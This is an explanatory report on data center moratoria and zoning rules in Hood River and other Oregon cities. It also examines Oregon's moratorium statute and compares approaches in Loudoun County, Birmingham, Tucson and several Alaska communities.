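According to the April meeting packet, the new code would let the city study the effects of data centers, develop zoning and standards for them, and review proposals under "clear and objective criteria". But the city had begun the rewrite for other reasons. It first audited the existing code, then hired the consulting firm MIG to help revise it in four batches. Columbia Gorge News reported that the packet for a June 23 council briefing, apparently in 2025, gave the purpose as "not to address policy issues" but to make the code easier to use and consistent with state law.

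Rules for data centers require policy decisions about which zones should allow them, how large they may be, and whether officials should be able to refuse one that meets every written standard. The moratorium therefore depended on using the rewrite to make these decisions, which was outside the rewrite's original purpose.

The city's way of consulting residents also suited a general code update better than a debate about data centers. Staff and MIG published short "Topic of the Week" questionnaires and planned to give the council the answers. Kevin Liburdy, the city's principal planner, said people may not have time to read hundreds of pages of code but do care about what gets built in their town, according to Columbia Community Connection's *City of Hood River Seeks Input on Development Code Update*. A questionnaire can show whether residents want data centers at all, but it is less useful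 for setting a noise limit or deciding how much water a cooling system may use, because those decisions require advice from engineers and the utilities.

It isn't yet clear how the new code will regulate data centers. If the city follows the packet's wording, it will write measurable standards, and a developer who meets them can expect approval. Anchorage chose a permit that its planning commission can refuse even when a project meets the numerical standards. Hood River could also exclude data centers from every zone. That rule would be simple to write, and the city would probably lose little because land is already short.

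### The renewal

Walker reports in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*, published on November 17, that the council has renewed the moratorium, so it will not lapse on December 31, 2026. Anyone considering a project would need to get the new end date from the city. In April, the council had hoped to have data center rules in force by the end of the year, but the renewal suggests that it did not expect to meet that date.

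Walker called the resolution "largely symbolic" and said it recorded the council's concerns about large-scale data centers. Cavaleri said something similar in April. If large data centers are the council's main concern, the lack of land already largely prevents them.

In October, Governor Tina Kotek had already told Oregon's Department of Environmental Quality to stop issuing certain air and water permits for data centers through July 2027. Large data centers usually need an air permit for their backup generators, so a big project in Hood River would probably have stalled even without the city's pause. The pause still matters because the state's order does not stop a developer from filing a land-use application under the old code, and a small data center might not need the state permits at all.

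Renewing the pause carried little political risk. A poll for OPB found that almost two in three likely Oregon voters wanted a temporary ban, and both main candidates for governor supported a moratorium.

Oregon's legislature convenes in January 2027, and OPB expects it to take up data center regulation. That gives Hood River a reason to wait that it didn't have in April, since new state rules could force the city to rewrite whatever it adopted this winter. But the legislature may fail to agree, as Alaska's did in May, so the city would be wise to keep drafting its own standards.

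## Does Oregon law let a city pause data center applications?

Oregon law lets a city pause data center applications, but only for a limited time and only after the city notifies the state, holds a public hearing and justifies the pause in writing. Hood River's moratorium may not fit the statute's timetable. The council adopted it two weeks after first voting on the idea, although the law calls for 45 days' notice. It also set an end date 248 days away, although a pause to write new rules can normally last only 120 days at first. The city may be able to justify both differences, but news reports on the votes don't explain them.

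### Why the filing date matters

Oregon cities need a way to stop applications because a new zoning rule doesn't affect a project whose developer has already applied. Under section 227.178 of the Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS), a city must judge an application by the standards "applicable at the time the application was first submitted". That wording appears in Justia's *2011 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2011), and the Court of Appeals of Oregon (1990) quoted the same sentence. The City of Hillsboro described the same rule to residents in 2026 and added that its staff must approve any application that meets the standards.

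If a developer files an incomplete application and supplies the missing information within 180 days, the city still applies the rules that were in effect on the original filing date. A company could therefore file an incomplete application the week before a city adopts noise limits, then spend almost six months finishing it under the old code.

Any public debate about stricter rules gives developers a reason to file quickly. Hillsboro Mayor Beach Pace said the city gave only a day's notice of its July 27 meeting so that technology companies couldn't rush in applications first, Bartholomew reported. A moratorium keeps developers from filing under the old rules while the city rewrites its code.

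### What counts as a moratorium

The rules are in ORS 197.505 to 197.540. The current text, in the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute*, doesn't define "moratorium", but section 197.524 provides a practical test. A local government that makes a "pattern or practice" of delaying or stopping the permits needed for construction must adopt either a moratorium under the statute or a public facilities strategy, a plan for managing development when services are short.

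The section makes an exception for permits that conflict with the local plan or land-use rules, so a city whose code already bans data centers can reject one without a moratorium.

A pause can be a moratorium under Oregon law whatever officials call it. The city of Stayton once refused to consider annexation requests until it had updated its inventory of buildable land. In 1999 the state's Land Use Board of Appeals, which hears land-use disputes, ruled that this was a moratorium under the definition then in force, according to *Moratoria*, the board's set of case summaries. Johnson and Huegel (2026), in *Data Center Potential Policy Options*, advised commissioners in Clackamas County, near Portland, that they could not tell staff to stop processing data center applications without first following the moratorium statute.

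### The two grounds for a pause

A city can justify a moratorium by a shortage of public facilities, such as water or sewers, or by a "compelling need". The requirements differ:

| | Shortage of public facilities | Compelling need, on urban land |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | New development would need more capacity than the facilities have | Existing rules cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" |
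| Other findings | The pause covers only the areas with a shortage, and the city has met housing and economic needs as far as possible in sharing out any remaining capacity | The pause does not unreasonably restrict housing, commercial or industrial supply; alternatives are unsatisfactory; the harm outweighs effects on other local governments; the city has the resources to finish its new rules in time |
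| First period | Six months from the date the city adopts a plan to fix the shortage, which it must do within 60 days | 120 days |
| Extensions | Up to three, of at most six months each | At most six months each, with no stated limit on the number |

On either ground, the city must write to the Department of Land Conservation and Development, the state's planning agency, at least 45 days before the final public hearing. It must also adopt written findings. To extend a moratorium, the city must give the department 14 days' notice, hold another hearing, and find that the problem persists and that the city is making reasonable progress on it.

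A pause can last for years when a city can measure the shortage behind it, as in Sandy, a small city southeast of Portland. Sandy's sewage plant had violated its discharge permit, and a federal consent decree capped new connections. In the City of Sandy's *Resolution No 2026-04* (2026), the council calculated that the city had sewer capacity for the equivalent of 369.1 more homes and enacted its fifth moratorium since October 2022. Sandy had extended each of the first four once and then replaced it, so none reached the limit of three extensions.

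### How strict is the "compelling need" test?

A city that pauses data center applications to write better rules will usually have to show a compelling need, a standard the Oregon Land Use Board of Appeals has called stringent. The closest precedent to Hood River's situation is probably the board's decision in *Kovash v. Columbia County* (2015).

In April 2015 Columbia County adopted a 120-day moratorium on marijuana dispensaries and outdoor growing sites. The county's zoning ordinance had no rules for either, and the county wanted to wait until the state finished its own regulations so that it wouldn't have to write zoning rules and then revise them within a year. A medical marijuana grower appealed.

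The board struck down the moratorium. The county itself had found that zoning could deal with the harms it feared, such as strong odors and dispensaries near children, so it could have adopted zoning rules. The board held that avoiding duplicate work was "not a sufficient justification" for skipping the normal planning process. The county also had about 14 months to regulate dispensaries before it acted, and the state was not yet licensing recreational marijuana businesses.

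Under that reasoning, if a city wants a pause because its code has a gap that a zoning rule would fix, it has to explain why it can't adopt the rule right away. A data center moratorium is easier to justify than Columbia County's in one respect, because a developer can apply for a data center at any time.

Other rulings have been more favorable to cities. In a 1990 case involving the city of Bandon, the board held that a city needs only "reasonably available" information, not the most detailed studies. The board also accepted Bandon's finding that it could finish its new rules in time, because the city had described the measures it was considering and hired more staff. The outcome of these cases depends heavily on how carefully the city writes its findings.

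### How Hood River's pause fits the statute

The reports on Hood River's votes don't name the ground the council relied on, describe its findings or mention a notice to the state. Without those details, it is unclear from the dates whether the moratorium met the statute.

The city would have had to notify the state by March 13 to hold a final hearing on April 27. That was a month before Stepina's request came to the council. Staff could have sent the notice by then if they knew the request was coming. But on April 13 the council was still asking them to draft a resolution, and Columbia Gorge News didn't mention a public hearing when it described the April 27 vote.

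A moratorium adopted on April 27 on the compelling need ground would have expired on August 25 unless the council extended it, and there is no report of an extension before November. On the shortage ground, if Hood River had adopted a plan to fix the shortage by the last permitted day, June 26, the pause could have run until December 26, five days before the city's end date. The pause's length is therefore close to what the shortage ground allows, but the council's reported reasons were the code, the environment and jobs, with no mention of a lack of water or sewer capacity.

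If the resolution was mainly symbolic, as Walker suggested, the statute would matter more once staff began to turn developers away.

If the council did rely on a compelling need, the city's shortage of land would support a finding that the pause does little to restrict the supply of industrial space, because data centers barely fit in the city anyway. But the shortage would also make it harder to argue that data centers threaten irrevocable harm, and a challenger would surely quote Cavaleri's doubts about the need for a pause.

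Hood River would also have to explain why it didn't adopt a short data center ordinance while the larger rewrite continued, as Anchorage did in five weeks or less. Oregon requires less notice for such an ordinance than for a moratorium. A city must send a proposed code change to the state at least 20 days before the first hearing, and the state can't require more than 35 days' notice. The city could reply that good standards take time to write, which is true of noise and water limits but less so of a temporary cap on size.

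### Who could challenge it?

Only the Board of Appeals can review a moratorium, because the statute bars challenges in the circuit courts. Other local governments, state agencies, and anyone whose interests the moratorium substantially affects may appeal. A landowner qualifies if the moratorium prevents a use that the zoning allows, even without having spoken at the city's hearing. If the city failed to comply with the statute, the board must invalidate the moratorium.

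In a 1997 case, the board refused to reconsider a moratorium that nobody had appealed within 21 days after it became final. If Hood River's resolution became final on April 27, the deadline to appeal it was May 18, so a direct challenge to the original vote is probably too late. An extension opens a new 21-day period, but only for challenging the extension itself.

The renewal therefore needs its own findings. If the moratorium falls under the statute, one extension could last until June 30, 2027, at the latest. The council also couldn't use the renewal to change what the pause covers, because under a 2008 ruling, an extension that amends the original moratorium is invalid. Hood River would have a stronger case if it cited progress on its code rather than the coming legislative session, because waiting for new state rules is close to the reason that failed in Columbia County.

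### Hillsboro's 120 days

Hillsboro's timetable is easier to match to the statute. According to the City of Hillsboro, the council asked staff on June 9 to examine the steps for a moratorium. It voted 48 days later, on July 27, which left staff three days to send the required notice to the state. The city's announcements don't give the date of that notice. The one day's notice that Pace described was for the council meeting, which is a separate requirement.

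The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026) states that the city's legal findings "do not conclude" that data centers harm the local environment or economy. The findings identify enough possible problems to justify studying them. That is a sensible way to make policy, but the statute requires irrevocable public harm, and an opponent could argue that possible problems don't meet that standard. Hillsboro's best reply would be that it could not undo a data center approved under the old code, even if the studies later found harm.

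Most people who testified on July 27 supported the pause, but the Washington County Chamber of Commerce, the business group Westside Economic Alliance and three labor unions opposed it. The chamber wanted the city to complete its established planning process first and to wait for the governor's advisory council on data centers. The statute favors ordinary planning, which gave the chamber's first request some legal support. However, waiting for the planning process to finish without a pause would have let developers keep applying under the old code.

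The moratorium covers new and expanded data centers and battery storage sites, but not those whose developers had already applied. It applies only where the facility is a "primary use". According to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), a facility is a primary use if it exceeds any of these limits:

- 20% of the floor area of the buildings on the site
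- 20% of the original construction value
- 20% of the site's electrical capacity, or 20 MW

The electrical limit is probably the hardest for an ordinary business to meet. If a company's 40,000-square-foot office has 7,000 square feet of servers, the servers take up only 17.5% of the floor. But if they need 800 of the building's 1,200 kilowatts, they use two-thirds of its power and count as a primary use. The 20 MW figure matters for large factories. A plant with a 150 MW supply could not add a 25 MW server hall, even though the hall would use only 17% of the power.

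Unlike Anchorage's ordinance, Hillsboro's pause also covers a 2 MW building that holds little except servers.

Hillsboro used the time to change its code in two steps. In October the council unanimously approved rules on where data centers may go and how developers must seek approval, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). Design and environmental standards are due in early 2027. The City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026) explains that the city wants local studies first so that the standards can survive a legal challenge.

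The moratorium was due to expire on November 24. The council scheduled a November 17 vote on extending it until late May 2027. The Portland Focal published its article the day before the scheduled vote, and the city's project page doesn't give the result. To extend the moratorium, the council had to find that the original problem still existed. That would be harder to show after October, because the city then had rules on where data centers could go and lacked only the detailed standards.

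### Woodburn's pause and Washington County's refusal

Woodburn, a city between Portland and Salem, closely followed the statute's schedule. It notified the state on July 31, 2026, and 45 days later, on September 14, its council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium (City of Woodburn, 2026). The moratorium will end on January 12, 2027, unless it is extended.

Like Hood River, Woodburn had no applications, but Verrus, a California company, had looked at the city. Verrus told OPB that it had no near-term plans there (*Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers*, 2026). City Manager Scott Derickson said that a single project could need more water than the city was able to provide.

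The 120-day limit suggests that the city relied on a compelling need, although its concern sounds like a shortage of public facilities. A shortage finding would have required figures on capacity and expected demand, but Derickson said it was still unclear whether the city's systems could cope, and the pause will give staff time to find out.

Woodburn's moratorium also relies on a definition already in the city's code. It covers data storage, processing and information technology centers "as defined by the Woodburn Development Ordinance", according to the City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It does not apply to other industrial development.

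Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, had less reason to act. Daily Tidings reported that only eight parcels in the area under the county's direct control met the criteria for a data center, and all eight already had buildings on them. Nobody had applied to build a data center.

The commissioners settled for a resolution, and "a de facto moratorium" was a poor description of it. Oregon land-use rulings use that term when a local government stops issuing permits without formally adopting a moratorium, which section 197.524 is meant to prevent. The county doesn't seem to have done that, since it would still have to approve a project that met its criteria. Two cities in the county made similar decisions. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a ban, and Tigard told its staff to stop work on the issue.

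### Why did OPB call Hillsboro the first?

Bartholomew overlooked Hood River's earlier vote in an article for OPB. OPB's September article on Woodburn listed Hillsboro and Salem as cities with temporary bans but left out Hood River. Daily Tidings also left out Hood River.

None of them explains the omission. The reporters may have counted only moratoria that followed the state procedure, or they may not have known about a brief vote in a small city with no applications. The second explanation is simpler, and the omission is not evidence that Hood River's moratorium was invalid.

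### The separate pause on tax breaks

Oregon also has a statewide pause on data center tax breaks, which doesn't affect land use. In 2026 the legislature passed House Bill 4084, which stopped new data center tax exemptions in urban and suburban enterprise zones for one year from June 6, according to Johnson and Huegel. Local governments offer property tax relief in these zones to attract investment. The standard exemption lasts three years and covers new buildings and equipment, including a data center's expensive servers.

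The tax pause makes some projects less profitable but doesn't stop developers from applying to build them. Bartholomew reported that anger in Hillsboro grew that spring partly because residents learned that companies had secured decades of tax breaks. Those companies could still file more land-use applications under the new law, and Hillsboro's council had to adopt its own moratorium to stop them.

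## What happened in other places that wrote rules or paused applications?

The sponsors of Anchorage's rules wanted to avoid what had happened in Loudoun County, Virginia, which allowed data centers by right for years and then struggled to slow them down. Other places have since tried fixed standards, a council vote on each project, and outright bans. Only Loudoun has a long record, and most of the others adopted their rules in 2026.

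| Place | Size threshold | Vote | Projects already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, Virginia | None; the change covers data centers in three industrial zones | 7-2, March 18, 2025 | Many are exempt if the county accepted the application before February 12, 2025 |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Strictest rules above 200,000 square feet or 30 MW | 6-3, June 9, 2026 | Exempt unless they expand |
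| Tucson, Arizona | 25,000 square feet or 20 MW, in the May draft | 6-1, August 5, 2026 | The council had turned down a large proposal a year earlier |

### Loudoun County, Virginia

Residents of Loudoun mostly accepted data centers at first. By 2022 companies had begun to build on land they had bought years earlier, much of it in office and research parks near homes, according to D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*. The zoning allowed data centers by right, so the county held no hearings where residents could object. Opposition grew in 2023, when the utility Dominion Energy announced it would need four new overhead transmission lines.

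Loudoun County's Board of Supervisors began discussing tighter rules in the spring of 2022 and took almost three years to adopt them, while Anchorage took five weeks at most. By December 2024, Loudoun had 59.7 million square feet of data centers in its development pipeline, as Northcott reported in *Loudoun Board of Supervisors passes data center zoning amendments*. That is about 400 times the size of an average colocation center.

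The new rules require a special exception, which is like Anchorage's conditional use permit except that elected officials make the final decision. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* describes the steps as a staff review and public hearings before both the planning commission and the board.

Supervisors were more divided over the projects already under way, voting 5-4 to let many of them continue without a special exception. Supporters said companies had spent heavily in good faith under the old rules. State Senator Russet Perry objected that these projects would now go ahead with "no public input, no hearings, no transparency." By Northcott's count, 13 of the residents and business representatives who spoke on the question that night favored the exemption and eight opposed it.

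According to Brawley's memorandum, Loudoun had to let existing data centers keep their old rights. The close vote suggests that the board had some choice about unbuilt projects, though a narrower exemption might have led to lawsuits. In September 2026, eighteen months after the county changed its rules, two supervisors tried to apply the new review to 23 exempt, unbuilt projects whose applications predated the change, and the board put off the vote to get legal advice, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

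Anchorage's draft uses a 200-foot setback, a distance that Loudoun had decided was too short after years of complaints from neighbors. Data Center Dynamics reported in *Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia axe by-right data centers* that the president of the county's chamber of commerce supported the exemption in 2025 but objected to a 500-foot distance requirement, noting that the previous figure was 200 feet.

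Data center construction in Loudoun continued after the 2025 vote. *Beyond Loudoun* (Janney, 2026) reports that the county had 200 data centers operating and 117 more in the pipeline at the end of that year, but that new approvals were slowing and projects were increasing in Stafford, King George, Caroline and Louisa counties. Janney attributes the shift to tighter rules, local opposition, and shortages of land and power, so the special exception explains only part of it. The shift is still the best available evidence that developers look elsewhere when a popular location becomes difficult. A developer put off by Anchorage might similarly turn to the Matanuska-Susitna Borough.

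Loudoun gained a lot from the years of easy approval. Data centers supplied 38% of the county's general fund revenue and occupied less than 3% of its land, according to slides by its economic development director (Rizer, 2025, *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*). Supervisor Juli Briskman, who led the push for a pause, credited that money with helping to fully fund the schools. But she also told States Newsroom that the county had become "fiscally over reliant on data centers" (*Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes*, 2026).

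On November 17, 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications while it finished a second round of rules. The vote was 7-1 with one abstention, according to a Spanish-language news report, EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026). EcoPortal and Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, both give the length of the pause as 12 months. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, published on the night of the vote, gives it as 10 months.

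The pause may be open to legal challenge. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that in July the county attorney, Leo Rogers, had told the board that Virginia law permits moratoria only in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis. He also warned that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff approve administratively. The special exception helps the county because it sends new projects to the board, but the pause may still not cover exempt projects. EcoPortal reports that the pause covers applications the board decides and that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned of legal disputes.

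### Birmingham, Alabama

Birmingham started with a pause, as Hood River did, but finished its rules before the pause ran out. On March 3, 2026, the city council suspended consideration of new data center proposals for 180 days, and it adopted an ordinance on June 9.

Birmingham's ordinance sorts data centers into classes by size and sets 20 requirements for the largest, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Birmingham approves data center ordinance, facing public’s criticism*. A hyperscale data center must recirculate its cooling water, stand at least 500 feet from residential zones, and occupy a lot of at least five acres. Except in emergencies, it may generate its own power only from solar panels or fuel cells. Its developer must study the noise before and after construction, whereas Anchorage's draft requires only a prediction of the noise.

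An earlier version would also have required a special exception, and therefore a public hearing, for every hyperscale project. City staff dropped that rule between April and June for projects that meet all the written requirements. The result is close to the fixed standards that Nichols preferred.

More than 50 speakers asked the council to change the draft. They mainly wanted the hearing restored, the distance from homes doubled to 1,000 feet, and numerical limits on noise, air pollution and heat. Birmingham's standards apparently required noise studies but set no noise limit specific to data centers. This is a weakness because if a city gives up the hearing, its written standards have to cover whatever neighbors would have raised there.

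Council member Josh Vasa explained in Government Technology's *Birmingham, Ala., City Council Addresses Data Center Vote* that the council did not amend the draft because an amendment would have required another four weeks of notice and a new hearing. He worried that data centers with existing permits would apply to expand in the meantime. The pause had almost 12 weeks left and covered expansions as well as new buildings, so his concern makes sense only if the pause did not bind exempt projects. Other members said the city attorney had advised them that it did not.

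The largest exempt project was a multibillion-dollar AI data center that the cloud company Nebius was developing in the Oxmoor Valley neighborhood. The pause and the ordinance would apply to it only if Nebius expanded its plans. The council president, Wardine Alexander, said she learned the project's scope only after it was under way, because staff handle such applications without the council. By June, Nebius and the city faced a lawsuit over the project.

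Salt Lake City's council approved a temporary pause in November, but an existing agreement may let a proposed data center in the Northpoint area go ahead under current zoning, as Stevens reported in *Salt Lake City approves temporary data center pause* (2026).

Birmingham's pause was due to end around August 30, and nobody could test the new standards before then. It is therefore too early to know whether developers find 20 fixed requirements easier to deal with than a hearing.

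### Tucson, Arizona

Tucson took longer than Anchorage or Birmingham and wrote stricter rules. In August 2025 its mayor and council declined to go forward with a proposed data center called Project Blue, then told staff to draft regulations. The staff held four public meetings and consulted technical experts. The planning commission heard testimony in June 2026 and sent the draft back for more research, according to the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026). The council adopted the rules on August 5, and they took effect on September 4.

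In April, Tucson's draft covered any data center above 50 MW or 25,000 square feet and required 1,320 feet between the building and homes, according to the City of Tucson's *Large-Scale Data Centers Proposed Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026). By late May, the city had lowered the power threshold to 20 MW and doubled the distance to 2,640 feet, or half a mile, according to its revised fact sheet. The city's summary of the adopted rules mentions "enhanced separation distances" without numbers, so a developer would need to check the final text for both figures.

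Tucson's reduction from 50 MW to 20 MW probably mattered less than it seems, because most data centers would reach the floor-area threshold of 25,000 square feet first. A building of that size would need 800 watts per square foot to reach 20 MW, which is very dense even for AI equipment once hallways and cooling rooms are included. Anchorage has only an electrical threshold, which a 19 MW building would not reach. Adding a floor-area test like Tucson's would cover most such buildings.

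The distance requirement matters more. A half-mile rule closes off about 500 acres around a single house, while Anchorage's 200-foot rule closes off about 3 acres. In a built-up city, a half-mile rule could keep data centers off most industrial land without explicitly banning them.

Tucson also left the decision to elected officials. Under the May draft, a large data center could not get approval by right or through a special exception in any zone. The developer would have to seek a rezoning or a major amendment to an area plan, with a public hearing before a zoning examiner and a final vote by the mayor and council. The adopted rules use the same planning processes. Unlike an Anchorage developer, who has a reasonable claim to a permit after meeting the criteria, a Tucson developer has to win a political vote.

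Other governments in the area made different choices that fall. Pima County, which surrounds the city, narrowly passed a 120-day pause in September (Cree, 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*). In October, the council in the suburb of Oro Valley voted 7-0 in a 10-minute special session to remove standalone data centers from its zoning districts (De Leon, 2026, *Oro Valley bans standalone data centers, sets aside permit approach for now*). The suburb's planning commission had recommended allowing some of them by conditional use permit.

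Tucson's rules have been in force for only three months, which is too short to show how developers will respond. The council's rejection of Project Blue is more informative. The council could refuse the project without any data center rules because the project needed its approval.

### Alaska after Anchorage's vote

Alaska had attracted proposals for as many as 15 data centers by October 2026 (Herbert, 2026, *In Fairbanks, Interior Secretary Burgum touts deregulation and data centers*). Local governments outside Anchorage have mostly become more cautious since the spring.

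Sitka's planning staff first proposed an approach much like Anchorage's, which was to define data centers and allow them by conditional use permit in five districts, including the industrial and waterfront ones. Without a definition, they said, the city might have to treat a data center like a self-storage facility. Their case for acting was stronger than Anchorage's in one respect. Sitka runs on an isolated grid supplied entirely by hydropower, and the staff memo estimated that one megawatt can support 100 to 300 high-demand homes, Alaska News reported. By that estimate, even a 2 MW data center could use as much power as 200 to 600 of those homes.

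The planning commission recommended a ban instead because of concerns about conditional use permits. Commissioner Wendy Alderson feared that the commission would have its "hands tied" if a project met the ordinary requirements for a permit, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Her colleague Jacquie Foss did not oppose conditional use in principle, but wanted conditions on energy, air quality and broadband first. Requiring a permit gives officials little control if the code provides few grounds for refusing it. Anchorage partly addressed this problem by adopting standards for noise and utilities along with the permit.

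Alaska News, using the city's draft minutes, reported that 11 of the 16 people who testified wanted a ban. The Sentinel counted six and said the other ten urged caution or restriction. The commission's recommendation was not on the Sitka Assembly's October 27 agenda, and there was no report of an Assembly vote by early December. Until the Assembly acts, Sitka has neither a ban nor a permit process for data centers.

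On August 27, the Fairbanks North Star Borough Assembly asked the state and Congress to halt large commercial data centers until officials have standards for electricity, water and air quality. It was the only item on both of the borough's lists of priorities for 2027, according to KUAC's *In legislative priorities, Fairbanks North Star Borough Assembly doubles up* (2026). The request is not binding. The borough's mayor later proposed a local pause on permits for large data centers through 2027.

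Fairbanks had a reason to ask for federal help because the federal government had earlier that year invited proposals to lease land for data centers at three Alaska military sites, two of them in the Interior. The third, Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, is in Anchorage. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, but it is less certain how far that exemption covers a private tenant. A data center on the base might therefore avoid Anchorage's conditional use permit requirement while drawing on the same strained gas supply.

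In March, the Matanuska-Susitna Borough Assembly had instead voted to seek a data center partner, overriding the mayor's veto. The resolution set up a two-year partnership with Terra Energy Center Corp., whose parent company wants a large customer for a planned coal-fired power plant. Borough staff were to help look for companies interested in sites near Port MacKenzie, Big Lake or a proposed road. But the borough did not commit to selling land or allowing a data center, Alaska Public Media reported. More than a dozen people testified against data centers that night, and about three spoke in favor.

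Petersburg is the clearest test in Alaska because it has an actual project. Greensparc, the company behind the Cordova center, and Mazzella Alaska want to put a data center of up to 2 MW in about 1,500 square feet of a closed cannery. On November 30 the borough assembly voted 4-3 to stop issuing permits for all data centers through September 2027, including those with pending applications, according to Alaska News' *Petersburg Assembly votes 4-3 to pause data center permits* (2026). The agenda lists final action for December 14, so the assembly may vote again.

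Earlier in November the assembly had advanced a narrower pause that would have covered only data centers that exceeded the grid's capacity, ran on generators or lacked closed-loop cooling. Members then voted 5-2 to widen it. Mayor Bob Lynn, who voted no, said the town had enough power. Mazzella's president, Tara Favilla, said delay would deprive Petersburg of jobs and the restoration of a nearly 100-year-old pier. The developer had already threatened to sue when the planning commission recommended a moratorium, according to an Alaska News headline. Anchorage's ordinance would not cover this project, because its 2 MW size is a tenth of the ordinance's 20 MW threshold.

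None of these governments appears to have copied Anchorage's text. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Data Center Control New Issue for Sitka* (2026) quotes Sitka's draft, which defines a data center by what its equipment does, sets no minimum electrical load, and excludes server rooms that handle data produced locally by another permitted use. The examples reported from the staff memo are Petersburg, Wrangell and Cordova. In Fairbanks, the sponsor of the request pointed to moratoria and bans across the country. The only reported borrowing is still the water language in Senate Bill 250.

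### How much can these cases show?

The most reliable finding is that new rules may not fully cover projects already under way. In Loudoun, Birmingham and perhaps Salt Lake City, such projects avoided at least part of the rules. Petersburg's attempt to stop a pending project led to a threat of litigation. These cases support the decision by Anchorage and Hood River to act before anyone applied, and that conclusion does not depend on guessing what developers would otherwise have done.

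The effect on construction is much harder to measure. At least 76 cities, counties and towns had tried a moratorium or ban by August 2026, according to a National League of Cities count that Alaska News cited. Local governments often act because residents already oppose data centers, and that opposition can discourage developers even without a new rule. If applications drop after a rule passes, the cause might be the rule, the opposition, or a shortage of power.

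The effect of rules is even harder to judge in places that have had no applications. A company that reads Anchorage's ordinance and chooses another city doesn't have to tell anyone. If Hood River never gets a data center, its moratorium might be the reason, but so might the lack of large sites.

Inquiries to utilities would be better evidence than permit applications, because a company planning a large data center needs to know early whether it can get power. If Chugach Electric published the total megawatts of data center inquiries it received before and after March 2026, without naming the companies, Anchorage could at least see whether interest had changed. It would also need the figures from Matanuska Electric, because a fall at Chugach and a rise at Matanuska would suggest that developers had moved to the neighboring utility's area.
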